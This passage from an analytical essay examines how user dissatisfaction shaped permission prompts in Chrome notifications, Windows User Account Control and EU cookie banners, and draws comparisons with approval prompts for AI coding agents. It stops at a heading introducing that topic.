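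The original rules affected few requests. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google replaced the rule about three denials with a machine-learning model that predicts the user's answer. The model uses her recent responses to permission requests, how many she has seen, and whether she clicked or typed just before the current request. Chrome uses the model only if she has seen at least four ordinary requests in the past 28 days. The model also covers requests for location.

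In data from June 2023, Chrome used the model for 43% of notification requests on desktop computers and showed the quiet version for 96% of those. Users granted about 1% of these quieted requests, which Harbach and colleagues report as a precision of 99%.

That number makes the model look more accurate than it may be, because the quiet version itself makes people less likely to say yes. The developers had trained the model so that at most 5% of the requests it quieted would be ones the user would have granted from an ordinary prompt. Suppose the true share was 5%. If the quiet version cut grants by 79%, as the chosen desktop design did in the 2019 test, then

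share granted after quieting = 5% × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 1%

Google could measure a precision of 99% even if the model was wrong about one request in twenty. Harbach and colleagues acknowledge that they expected fewer grants from the less visible version. The design had changed by 2023, so the 79% figure is only a rough guide.

They also surveyed about 13,100 people who had just received a quiet request. 84% found it at least moderately helpful that Chrome had blocked the request, and on a separate question, 24% felt at least moderately uneasy about it. Those who explained their unease most often said they wanted more control. About half of all respondents hadn't noticed the quiet request before being asked about it.

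A quarter of those asked said they would be very or extremely likely to allow the website's request, far more than the 1% who did so in the usage data. People often don't do what they say they will, but many may also not have known how to allow the request, since only 40% chose an action that would have helped them reverse the block. Only 1.3% of the people invited took the survey, so its respondents may not be typical. Even so, the survey shows how a feature can earn a high satisfaction score while most of its users don't know how to override it.

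Google has since extended this approach. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes a system that uses models on the user's device and on Google's servers to estimate how likely they are to grant a request. TechRadar's *Despise internet pop-ups?* reported that Google was trying a version that used Gemini Nano, a small language model, in an early test release of Chrome.

### Permissions that expire

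A person may grant a permission and later stop wanting it, so Chrome also withdraws some permissions automatically. Google announced in 2024 that Chrome would revoke permissions from sites that users no longer visit. In October 2025 it extended this to notifications from sites that users haven't interacted with recently. Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* justified the change by reporting that users interact with less than 1% of notifications. That figure probably overstates how many are unwanted, since someone can read a news alert without clicking on it. Users can restore a permission or turn the feature off, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* (2025). By August 2026, Android Authority (2026) had reported Google's claim that its protections had significantly reduced unwanted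 notifications.

Phones have changed in a similar way. Early versions of Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or not install the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. In 2015 Android began asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera, when an app first needed them. The request then appears while the user is doing something that may explain it, and the user can refuse it and keep the app. Since 2020 Android has also removed sensitive permissions from apps that people haven't used for a few months.

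Expiry partly addresses Wang and colleagues' objection to saved approvals, because a program's access can shrink without the user remembering to review it. But expiry doesn't protect users from a program that often misuses a permission, so Chrome separately revokes notification permission from sites that deceive or spam people.

### Refusing by default and approving by default

Chrome's developers saw that people refused most notification requests, so they made the browser quietly refuse them by default. Other companies have used high approval rates to justify acting without asking. Anthropic, for example, cited a 97% approval rate in support of automated review. In both cases, the company predicts the user's answer instead of asking. A metric that counts interruptions would improve either way, even though Chrome's change gives websites less access and automated review gives an agent more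 freedom to act.

Wrongly approving a request can also do more harm than wrongly blocking one. If Chrome wrongly blocks notifications, the user misses some messages until she finds the icon, whereas an agent that wrongly runs a command may delete her files before she knows about it. A company therefore needs a stronger justification for automating approval when users approve 97% of requests than for automating refusal when they refuse 97%.

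With notifications, it is also easier to measure what users lose when requests are refused by default. People grant notification requests often enough for Google to see within ten days whether the quiet version was reducing how many they granted. Harmful agent actions are too rare for such a quick check, so a company that used Google's method and kept asking a random sample of users would probably also need to plant dangerous requests.

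An agent's maker can't simply copy Chrome's default, because refusing commands would often stop the work the developer asked for. Someone reading a news site loses almost nothing if the site can't send her notifications. People are therefore more satisfied with automatic refusal when they mostly don't want what the program is asking for, and with automatic approval when they need it to finish a task. The change to Chrome's notification requests fits the prediction that complaints lead companies to reduce prompts, but it tightened control over what websites could do.

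## Windows User Account Control from 2006 to today

Before Windows Vista, nearly any program on a home computer could change the whole system. Windows accounts have either standard rights, which cover a user's own files and settings, or administrator rights, which also cover system files, security settings and other people's accounts. A program normally gets the rights of whoever starts it. *A Black Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least Privilege Incompatibilities* (Chen, Dunagan and colleagues) reported before Vista's release that most Windows users ran with administrator rights all the time. An attacker who took over any of their programs could therefore take over the computer.

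Microsoft couldn't move everyone to standard accounts without breaking much of the existing software. Developers assumed that users were administrators, and their programs often depended on administrator rights by accident, for example by saving a user's preferences in an area meant for the system. People stayed administrators so that their software would run, which left developers with little reason to fix it. Windows itself also required these rights unnecessarily. Russinovich notes in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that Windows XP users needed administrator rights even to look at the time zone setting.

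Microsoft tried to break this cycle with User Account Control (UAC), which it introduced in Vista. It released Vista to businesses in November 2006 and to consumers in January 2007.

### How the Vista prompt worked

Fathi, in *User Account Control*, described the procedure in October 2008, when he was the Microsoft vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows:

1. The first account on a computer is an administrator account. When its owner signs in, Windows creates two sets of rights, one standard and one full, and programs start with the standard set.
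2. When an operation needs administrator rights, such as installing software or turning off the firewall, Windows pauses it.
3. Windows switches to a separate "secure desktop", where other programs can't display a fake prompt, and asks for approval.
4. The user approves or cancels. Someone with a standard account needs an administrator's password instead, so a parent can decide what a child installs.
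5. If the user approves, the program runs with full rights.

The prompt therefore covers a whole program, although Russinovich points out that it appears to cover only the operation it describes. Someone who approves an installer approves everything the installer does. This makes a UAC approval broader than approval of a coding agent's request to run one command.

Vista also used the same dialog both for confirmations, such as when a user opened the device manager, and for permission requests from programs.

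### Complaints, and how many people switched it off

Users disliked the prompts from the start. Computerworld reported that complaints had forced Microsoft to reduce the number of prompts even before Vista went on sale. Apple made a television commercial mocking them, and Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* called UAC Vista's "most maligned feature". In feedback that Fathi quotes, one user objected to confirming "what I just told the computer to do". Another found the prompts annoying but was glad that they made the children ask for a password.

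Some complaints exaggerated how often prompts appeared. In Microsoft's *UAC BS* (2007), an employee recalls an acquaintance who said that he saw prompts "all the time", including when he logged on. Windows suppressed prompts at logon, so he can't have seen them then. The employee said he saw about two a day himself. This is one anecdote from someone defending the product, but it shows why the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of prompts.

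The editor of *Maximum PC* claimed that UAC was "so annoying that most users turn it off after mere moments". To check this, Microsoft looked at 9 million user sessions from October to December 2007, excluding its own employees' computers. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reports that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%.

The editor was wrong about most users, but the fact that UAC was on in 88% of sessions doesn't show that people accepted the prompts. Fathi admits that the setting for turning UAC off was hard to find, so many people who hated it may have left it on. The rise from 84% may also reflect new buyers who hadn't yet looked for the setting. If the other 12% of sessions belonged to people who had turned UAC off, roughly one consumer in eight had made the effort to do so.

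### Prompts meant to annoy

At a security conference in April 2008, David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, said, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users," according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). Cross said Microsoft needed "a heavy hammer" to get people to stop running as administrators and software makers to stop requiring it.

Others at Microsoft describe this more gently. Fathi says the prompts were meant to inform users and give them control. Russinovich says their main purpose was convenience, since people who had to switch to an administrator account for each task would switch once and stay there. All three agree that Microsoft wanted to change how developers wrote software.

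Fathi's figures suggest that the strategy worked:

| | Vista soon after release | Vista in 2008, after Service Pack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent prompts | 17 | 29 |

The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%, but the share of sessions with a prompt fell by only a third. Most of the programs that developers fixed must have had few users, or people must have kept seeing prompts from other sources. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Its share of the most frequent prompts grew, which Fathi attributes to other companies reducing theirs.

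Developers' improvements explain only part of the decline. As Fathi notes, people install more software and change more settings when a computer is new, so they would have seen fewer prompts over time even if no developer had changed anything. The data also came from customers who had volunteered to share it, and Microsoft had no comparison group using Vista without prompts. But ageing computers can't easily explain why so many fewer programs needed administrator rights, and developers had an obvious reason to make that change.

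When a developer rewrites a program to run with standard rights, the user sees one fewer prompt and the program can do less damage, whereas deleting a prompt leaves the program's rights unchanged. The rewrite also helps users who never read prompts and people with standard accounts, on which the program previously failed.

### What users did with the prompts

The prompts seem to have been less effective at helping users decide. Fathi reports that consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after Service Pack 1. He was "obviously concerned" that they were responding out of habit. The rates alone can't confirm that. Windows itself caused a growing share of the prompts, and users had little reason to refuse those, which could explain the small rise.

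In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new Windows 7 designs that highlighted verified publishers and showed where a file came from, 83% could explain the prompt. Fathi doesn't say how many people took part or whether the two tests were otherwise alike, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. People who understand a prompt may still approve a bad request.

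*Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) combined a user study with interviews of 45 people. All 45 used administrator accounts, and 69% didn't use UAC correctly. About 91% were unaware of the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator account. They knew standard accounts mainly for their restrictions.

The sample is small, but the last finding helps explain why UAC was so unpopular. People noticed every interruption and didn't know what it was for, so they could hardly take the protection into account when they rated UAC. The finding also suggests a limit to Cross's strategy. UAC may have persuaded developers to stop requiring administrator rights, but these users kept their administrator accounts.

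### What changed in Windows 7

Fathi promised that Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009, would address "customer feedback and satisfaction issues" with the prompts. Vista had offered only two choices, to see every prompt or none. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four:

- always ask, as in Vista
- ask when programs try to change the system, but not when the user changes Windows settings
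- do the same without switching to the secure desktop
- never ask

Microsoft made the second level the default. It mostly dropped confirmations of actions users had started and kept permission requests from other companies' programs. Windows did this by automatically giving most of its own components administrator rights when they needed them, a process called auto-elevation.

Microsoft chose the default partly on the basis of an experiment. In *Update on UAC*, a post from February 2009, DeVaan says the company gave half of a group of "regular people" the new setting and the other half the Vista setting, all on the same early version of Windows 7. People who saw more than two prompts in a session found them irritating. That happened in 1 in 6.7 sessions (about 15%) with the Vista setting and 1 in 24 (about 4%) with the new one.

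Microsoft also counted how many of the computers were infected with malware and found no meaningful difference. DeVaan doesn't say how many people took part, so the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Suppose malware infected 1% of computers with the Vista setting and 1.2% with the new one. Microsoft would have needed about 42,600 computers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, according to the formula used earlier for A/B tests.

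Two Microsoft employees, DeVaan and Russinovich, gave other reasons to think the missing prompts mattered little. DeVaan said that UAC helps most before software is installed, when Windows still showed a prompt under the new default, and that malware already running could avoid actions that triggered one. Russinovich judged the new default neither more nor less secure against malware than the old one. Their argument also implies that the prompts had protected people from malware less than many users believed.

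Microsoft measured how many prompts people would tolerate, compared two settings against that number and adopted the one with fewer prompts. This is unusually direct evidence that a satisfaction metric influenced how often users had to give approval. Microsoft wanted to reduce irritation, but DeVaan also wanted to avoid habituation.

### Better software or a looser rule

Microsoft had two ways to reduce prompts in Windows 7. It could rewrite Windows so that fewer tasks needed administrator rights, or it could stop asking about tasks that still needed them. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* makes it possible to distinguish the two, because it compares both settings with Vista after Service Pack 1:

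| Task | Windows 7, always ask | Windows 7, default |
|---|---|---|
| Use Windows Update | No prompts | No prompts |
| Set up a network | Fewer | No prompts |
| Change personalisation settings | Fewer | No prompts |
| Set up backups | Same number | No prompts |
| Move files and settings from an old computer | Same number | Fewer |

The "always ask" setting follows Vista's rule, so any reduction in that column comes from better software. Any further reduction under the default comes from its looser rule. Backups, for example, still needed administrator rights, but Windows no longer showed a prompt for them under the default. The comparison isn't wholly reliable, since it also lists no prompts for installing software under the default, which conflicts with Microsoft's other descriptions. But the general pattern agrees with Russinovich's account that Microsoft both rewrote parts of Windows and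 introduced auto-elevation.

Computerworld quoted Paul Cook, a Microsoft director, as expecting 29% fewer prompts than in Vista. He based this on internal and beta testing and said Microsoft had reduced "16 different points of prompting". The 29% combines both methods, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The looser rule alone could have removed more prompts than that. If Windows caused 40% of Vista's prompts, silencing all of them by default would have cut the total by 40%. Beta testers may have installed more software than most people, which would have made the reduction smaller, and Cook expected a larger one among less experienced users.

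These figures suggest that better software caused most of the decline during Vista's lifetime, when the rule for asking stayed the same. User dissatisfaction contributed by giving developers a reason to fix their programs. In Windows 7, Microsoft responded to dissatisfaction more directly by asking less often about actions that still needed administrator rights.

Since the Vista beta, many users had asked for a list of programs that Windows would always allow, so that they wouldn't have to approve the same program every day. Russinovich says that Microsoft understood the aggravation but refused because it thought developers would stop fixing their software if users no longer saw the prompts. Even if only administrators could edit the list, a developer could have the installer add the program.

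Microsoft controlled the prompt, knew how much people disliked it and had no obvious legal duty to keep it. The refusal therefore counts against the idea that satisfaction reliably removes prompts under the four conditions set out earlier. But Microsoft had its own reason to tolerate the complaints, since it expected Windows to become more secure and reliable if developers changed their programs. A company without such a long-term interest might have given users the list.

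### A prompt that users asked for

Under the new default in the test version of Windows 7, Windows no longer asked before changing the UAC level, because that level was itself a Windows setting. Critics pointed out that a program already running on the computer could therefore turn off all future prompts without the user knowing.

Microsoft at first defended the design. DeVaan argued that it wasn't a vulnerability, because malware would have to get onto the computer before it could change anything. Many readers replied that they were happy with the new default and wanted just one more prompt, for changes to the UAC level. One compared this to letting a child's friend take a drink from the fridge but wanting to know if he started removing the bedroom locks.

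Within about a day, Microsoft gave way and announced in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that the UAC control panel would itself need administrator rights and that changing the UAC level would trigger a prompt. The company compared this to entering an old password before setting a new one. Thurrott (2009), in *Microsoft backtracks on Windows 7 UAC*, mocked Microsoft for claiming that it had already planned the changes. In the announcement, Microsoft made that claim only about the control panel and said the new prompt was "due directly to the feedback".

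Microsoft therefore added an approval step to satisfy users, although the circumstances made this easy. Most people change the UAC level once at most, so the prompt would hardly ever interrupt them, and the people who commented on a Windows engineering blog cared more about security than the typical customer. Because the prompt would barely affect average irritation per session, a company that looked only at that measure would have had almost no reason to leave it out, but no reason to add it either.

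The episode also shows that a prompt can please people whether or not it protects them. One reader doubted that the prompt would have any real effect, since people routinely give installers full rights. Microsoft quoted another in its announcement, who said that customers might be wrong about the danger but were still the ones who bought and recommended Windows. Microsoft still denied that the missing prompt was a vulnerability, and added the prompt so that people would be comfortable with the new default.

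### Administrator Protection in Windows 11

Microsoft has since built a stricter system, Administrator Protection, that removes the exception it made for its own components in Windows 7. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a design in which an administrator signs in with standard rights only. When a program needs more, the user must approve the request through Windows Hello, which checks a PIN, fingerprint or face. Windows then uses a separate hidden account to give that program temporary administrator rights, and destroys them when the program closes. The system does not allow auto-elevation, so users must approve every such operation, including those that the Windows 7 default allowed without a prompt.

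Windows Hello takes more effort than clicking "yes", which might make people less likely to approve by reflex. But it checks who the user is, and a fingerprint scan doesn't show that she has read the request. Even if she hasn't, the separate account makes it harder for malware to interfere with a program that has administrator rights. Windows can also log each approval and refusal, which helps an organisation investigate an incident afterwards.

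Administrator Protection has rolled out slowly. Microsoft presented it in 2024, listed it in an optional update in October 2025 and then withdrew it. The company began releasing it again on 27 August 2026, turned off by default, according to its *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). Microsoft had earlier called the feature a new "security boundary" and promised to fix any reported security bugs, but in the August notes it says it doesn't classify the feature as a formal security boundary.

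IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* reports that by late 2026 Microsoft had distributed Administrator Protection to all devices running supported versions of Windows 11 through its monthly updates. It was still off by default, but Microsoft's security baselines for organisations turn it on. In some organisations that used it, users without administrator rights could sometimes no longer connect to a computer through Remote Desktop, and it caused errors in group policies until an update in October.

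Compatibility is a plausible reason to leave the feature off. With it on, programs running with administrator rights can't read settings saved in the user's normal profile and may lose access to network drives. Microsoft advises against using it on computers that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, two tools for running other operating systems inside Windows. In comments on Brink's forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, one person reported that AMD and Logitech services triggered approval prompts at every login. Two others said the feature had turned itself on or appeared on a family computer without warning, and both switched it off. A few forum posts can't show how common these problems are, but the repeated approval prompts resemble what happened in 2007, when programs written for the old rules produced prompts that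 their users had no reason to want.

Microsoft may also be leaving Administrator Protection off by default because people complained about Vista's prompts. The default alone doesn't show whether Microsoft is avoiding broken software or complaints, but its decisions over the next few years could. If compatibility is the main obstacle, Microsoft will probably turn the feature on for everyone once developers have adapted their programs. If it stays off for home users after that, while employers continue to impose it on their staff, Microsoft is more likely to be avoiding complaints.

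## Cookie banners in Europe: a disliked prompt that has survived

Microsoft could change the UAC prompt whenever it chose, but the law requires European websites to ask visitors before tracking them.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies keep a login or shopping basket working, while others let advertising firms track a person across many sites and build a profile of them. The EU's ePrivacy Directive originally let websites use cookies if they told visitors and gave them a chance to refuse. A 2009 amendment required websites to get consent before storing or reading anything that wasn't strictly necessary for the service, and gave member states until May 2011 to write this into national law.

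In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, raised the standard for consent, which a person must give freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and through a clear action. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, Austria's data protection authority doesn't let websites treat continued browsing as consent or tick boxes in advance, and it requires refusing to be as easy as accepting. A site that uses only necessary cookies doesn't need a banner.

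Any website can therefore lawfully remove its banner if it stops the tracking. Websites that keep both presumably think the tracking helps them more than the annoyance hurts them.

Cookie banners are a useful case for the theory because people clearly dislike them, yet they have survived fifteen years of complaints. The theory predicts this, because the law and advertising revenue both keep banners in place, so they fail the last of the four conditions for removal. Their survival isn't strong support for the theory, since it would also be expected if satisfaction never mattered. The design of banners is more informative, because websites must ask for consent but can choose the position, colours and buttons, and those choices give some indication of which metric they follow.

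### What websites optimise

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, examined 1,000 consent notices and found that 86% offered no option except a confirmation button. About 57% steered people towards accepting, for example by highlighting that button. The researchers then varied the notice on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors.

The first experiment moved the notice around the screen. Visitors were most likely to respond when it appeared at the lower left, perhaps because it covered text they wanted to read. In the second, visitors accepted tracking more often when given a simple choice between yes and no than when asked to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting "accept" or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect. Wording had less effect in the third experiment, which varied, for example, whether the notice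 mentioned cookies or data.

Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow third-party cookies if every box were unchecked by default. Like high acceptance rates, this figure is a poor guide to what people want, because someone who leaves the boxes unchecked may just want to read the page.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the consent pop-ups of 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common suppliers of consent software. Only 11.8% met three minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

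They also ran an experiment with 40 people, using the eight most common designs. Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when the first page had no button for refusing everything, and fell by 8 to 20 points when the first page offered more detailed choices. It made no difference whether the request was a banner at the edge of the screen or a barrier that blocked the page, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. If this result holds, a website owner who tracks only the consent rate has no reason to choose the less intrusive design, even if visitors would much prefer it.

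A site might make more money by hiding the refusal button, even though doing so irritates people. Suppose every visitor brings in 2 cents, plus another cent if they consent to tracking. If half of visitors consent, the average is 2.5 cents. If hiding the button raises consent to 72%, the average is 2.72 cents, so the site gains unless more than about 8% of its visitors leave. Most people will put up with one more click to read an article, particularly when the next site is likely to have a similar banner.

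More recent data come from TAGGRS, a company that sells data-collection tools to websites. *Românii sunt printre cei mai reticenți europeni când vine vorba de cookie-uri* reports its analysis of 17.4 billion events, such as page views, recorded by Google Analytics in the EU between January and September 2026. The share of events with full consent fell from 71.3% to 65.2%. The share with an active refusal also fell, from 13.9% to 12.6%. Partial consent and events with no recorded choice grew instead, which TAGGRS attributes partly to blocked banners, badly configured sites and bots.

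By September, events with full consent outnumbered those with an active refusal by about five to one. Because these figures count events, someone who reads fifty pages a day counts for much more than someone who reads one. National rates range from 50.7% in Romania to 96.3% in Lithuania. Differences in how websites design and configure their banners seem at least as likely to explain that gap as differences in attitudes to privacy.

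A banner can therefore have a high consent rate and still annoy many people. The consent rate measures the share of people who accept, and a site can raise it in ways that make people like the site less.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Browser extensions can hide banners or answer them automatically. Hiding a banner should count as refusal under European law, because the person has taken no action to consent. But the extension can't make the website comply.

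Browser makers tried a more general solution more than fifteen years ago. Do Not Track let users tick one setting to have their browser send every site a request not to track them. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, recounts that the advertising industry ignored the signal. No law required the industry to honor it. Advertisers also gained an argument in 2012, when Microsoft switched the setting on by default in Internet Explorer 10, because a signal that users had never chosen was weak evidence of what they wanted.

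Germany later repeated part of this experience. It created a legal framework for services that manage a person's consent across websites, but a government regulation left websites free to ignore the person's choices, so few people have reason to install such a service. According to Dachwitz, the federal data protection commissioner has certified only one.

Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, works much like Do Not Track. With each page request, the browser asks the site not to sell the user's data or share it with third parties. The important difference is that California legally requires websites to obey. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, counts twelve US states that now require this and reports that hundreds of thousands of sites have adopted the signal. Another Californian law will require every browser to offer such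 a signal by January 2027.

The American signal would not be enough to replace European banners. It is an opt-out, so a website may sell the data of anyone who doesn't send it, whereas in Europe a website must not track someone who hasn't consented. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) cites a peer-reviewed study from May 2026, which found that the signal could reduce the number of banners in Europe but not eliminate them unless the law changed. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent for storing unnecessary cookies on a device, even if nobody later sells the data.

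### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two articles that dealt with cookies. Article 88a would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR wherever personal data was involved. It exempted some uses from consent, required sites to let users refuse with one click, and barred sites from asking again for six months after a refusal.

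The more ambitious Article 88b would let users record their choices in a browser, operating system or separate program, which would send those choices to each website in a standard, machine-readable form. The site would have to follow them instead of displaying a banner. The Commission exempted media companies from this duty because it didn't want to endanger the advertising that pays for journalism.

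Accounts differ on how general the user's choice could be. Kollnig describes a browser setting that people would choose once. New Vision's *Kill the cookie banner, digital rights groups urge EU* (2026) reports that the article's supporters told EU institutions that users could set their preferences "once, and very rarely see another banner". But Dachwitz says that the Commission did not provide for a blanket refusal and wanted people to manage their choices for each website. The practical difference may be small if a program could send the same refusal to every site for the user, but it became important in the dispute over what the article would cost.

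### Why governments rejected it

Google warned member states that consent through the browser would make advertising revenue in the EU collapse. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, put the possible loss at 40 to 50 billion euros. *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung* reports that advertisers spent 63 billion euros online in the EU in a year. If PPC Land's figure is also yearly, the loss would be 63% to 79% of that spending, and most online advertising would have to disappear, including advertising that doesn't depend on profiles. The privacy group noyb called Google's figures "completely far-fetched" and said they assumed a central switch for turning off all advertising, which the Commission had never proposed.

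Germany, France and Poland also opposed the article. Cyprus, which was then chairing negotiations among member states' governments in the Council of the EU, circulated a revised text in June 2026. The Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents lists a text dated 17 June and received on 18 June. This was the draft that deleted Article 88b but kept Article 88a.

Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that the governments said they wanted a fuller assessment of the consequences. That is reasonable before changing how a large industry earns its money, but it would justify delay better than deletion. A government that expected no assessment, however, might see little difference between the two.

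The Council didn't settle its position that month. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time to study the whole package. In October the ambassadors considered a compromise from Ireland, which had taken over the chair, and failed to adopt it on the 7th before agreeing a revised text on the 21st. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) confirms the agreement. By then the governments had deleted Article 88a as well, as Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains. Some of its contents survive as amendments to the ePrivacy Directive:

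| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices sent by the browser | Websites must obey them, except media companies | Deleted |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Uses that need no consent | Include aggregated audience measurement and security | Six purposes, including audience measurement, security and measuring ads matched to the page |

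The longer list of exemptions should remove some banners. The Council's own website may lose its banner, because it asks visitors to accept optional cookies that produce anonymous, aggregated statistics. The change would also test whether the legal duty has kept banners in place. If websites that need only the exempt cookies drop their banners soon after the law changes, it probably has. If many continue to ask, habit, caution or the default settings of their consent software must matter more than they do in the theory.

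The waiting period matters more than it may seem. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of accepting each time a website asks, and the site remembers an acceptance for the rest of the year. If it asks her *n* times, then

chance that she has accepted = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

With a six-month wait, a site that she visits often can ask twice a year, and the chance that she accepts at least once is 19%. With a four-month wait, it can ask three times, and the chance is 27%. Germany wanted a three-month wait, with exceptions that would let websites ask sooner, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. A three-month wait allows four requests a year, which raises the chance to 34%. She could accept without changing her opinion of tracking, just by clicking the wrong button or losing patience once.

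Germany had won the argument over the browser signal but still voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia. It had also wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and simpler rules for small companies.

### The publishers' case

Websites that depend on advertising also have revenue at stake. The European Publishers Council's *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) warns that losing advertising revenue would lead to more paywalls and less reporting, because publishers can't absorb the loss and still offer the same journalism for free. The organisation welcomed the deletion of Article 88b but considers the rest of the Council's text a threat as well.

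The design experiments give some support to the first step of this argument. If moving one button changes consent rates by more than 20 points, a neutral browser setting could plausibly reduce consent greatly. Advertisers may then pay less to reach readers whose interests they don't know.

Kollnig accepts that journalism needs protecting and that revenue might dip in the short term, which he thinks legislators could soften with a gradual introduction. But he finds hardly any evidence of a large lasting loss. Online advertising didn't collapse in California, and companies that want to advertise will presumably keep doing so. However, California's rule covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it restricts advertising less than Article 88b might have. Publishers also worry about their share of advertising spending, which could shrink even if the total held up. Money could move from newspapers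 to companies such as Google and Meta, which collect a great deal of data on their own services.

The publishers still opposed the article, even though the exemption for media companies should have answered much of their concern. They argue that browser makers would gain power over their relationship with readers. This worry has some basis, since Google makes the most widely used browser and dominates the advertising market, but it doesn't fit well with Google's own opposition to the article. Kollnig adds that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* supported Global Privacy Control early on because they expected it to make them less dependent on Google.

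Counting all the lost revenue as a cost of the reform is also problematic, because some of it comes from people who consented only because the website hid the button for refusing. European law already requires refusal to be as easy as acceptance, so that part of the income depends on weak enforcement. Some publishers already ask readers to choose between paying and accepting tracking. Publishers can fairly say they need another source of money, but they have a weaker claim to money they earn through invalid consent.

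newmoney's *Ο GR.EC.A. στηρίζει την ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για τη διαγραφή του άρθρου 88b* reports another objection, raised by the Greek e-commerce association, that general consent through a browser may not be specific and informed enough for the GDPR. The objection is reasonable for acceptance, because a user who ticks "yes to everything" can't know which companies she is agreeing to. It doesn't apply to refusal, because the GDPR sets no such conditions for saying no.

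### The campaign to restore the signal

On 10 September 2026, nineteen organisations, businesses and academics asked the EU to restore Article 88b, in a campaign called "Kill the cookie banner". The signatories included noyb, the European Consumer Organisation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Rijo notes that they criticised most of the Digital Omnibus but defended this article as its only simplification that would benefit people.

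So the groups that most want to protect people from tracking were trying to abolish the prompt, while companies that profit from tracking were trying to keep it. Someone who measured protection by the number of prompts would wrongly conclude that the companies wanted more protection than the groups did.

The letter points to a more detailed signal, Advanced Data Protection Control, which the Vienna University of Economics developed with noyb and others. It lets people refuse consent or give it for particular purposes and companies, which would partly meet the objection about specific consent. But many people may not set such preferences, given how few of the visitors in Utz and colleagues' study were expected to tick an empty box.

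The decision now depends on the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. In September, Euractiv reported that they were divided on the browser signal and waiting for a study of cookie banners. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps were still far apart in early October. Parliament is expected to agree its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. It can't begin negotiations with the Council until then, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that the talks were still pending. Parliament could bring Article 88b back, but it would then have to persuade governments that have already rejected it.

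Complaints about banners therefore led the Commission to act, but only after more than a decade, and it cited no company's satisfaction score. The governments then blocked the measure that would have removed the most banners.

### A standing choice instead of many clicks

A website with a cookie banner earns money when a reader accepts tracking, which she may not want. By contrast, a company that makes an agent gains little from asking a developer to approve a command, and the developer usually wants the result. If a website could assume the reader's consent, it would have good reason to stop asking. Since it can't, it has a reason to design the banner so that she accepts, and to ask again if she refuses.

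Makers of coding agents and operators of European websites may therefore differ less than their prompts do. Both want users' approval with as little friction as possible. The maker of a coding agent can often get it by removing the prompt, whereas a European website has to keep the prompt and steer users toward accepting. If a law required approval for every agent action, agent makers might also keep their prompts but make approving much easier than refusing.

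One standing cookie preference could also express what a person wants better than hundreds of clicks. Websites keep asking her nearly the same question, and her view of advertising profiles probably doesn't change between one news site and the next, but her clicks vary with where each site puts its buttons. No individual website can influence a preference she sets in advance, when she isn't trying to read something else. She would still need to choose the setting herself, or companies could dismiss it as they dismissed Do Not Track in Internet Explorer.

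An agent's requests are less alike than cookie requests. Yan's experiment showed that people often want different answers within one category, such as deletion, so a single rule will be wrong for some requests. Mistakes can also be harder to undo. Someone who has refused all tracking can make an exception for a site she likes, but a file lost because she approved all deletions may not be recoverable.

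## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

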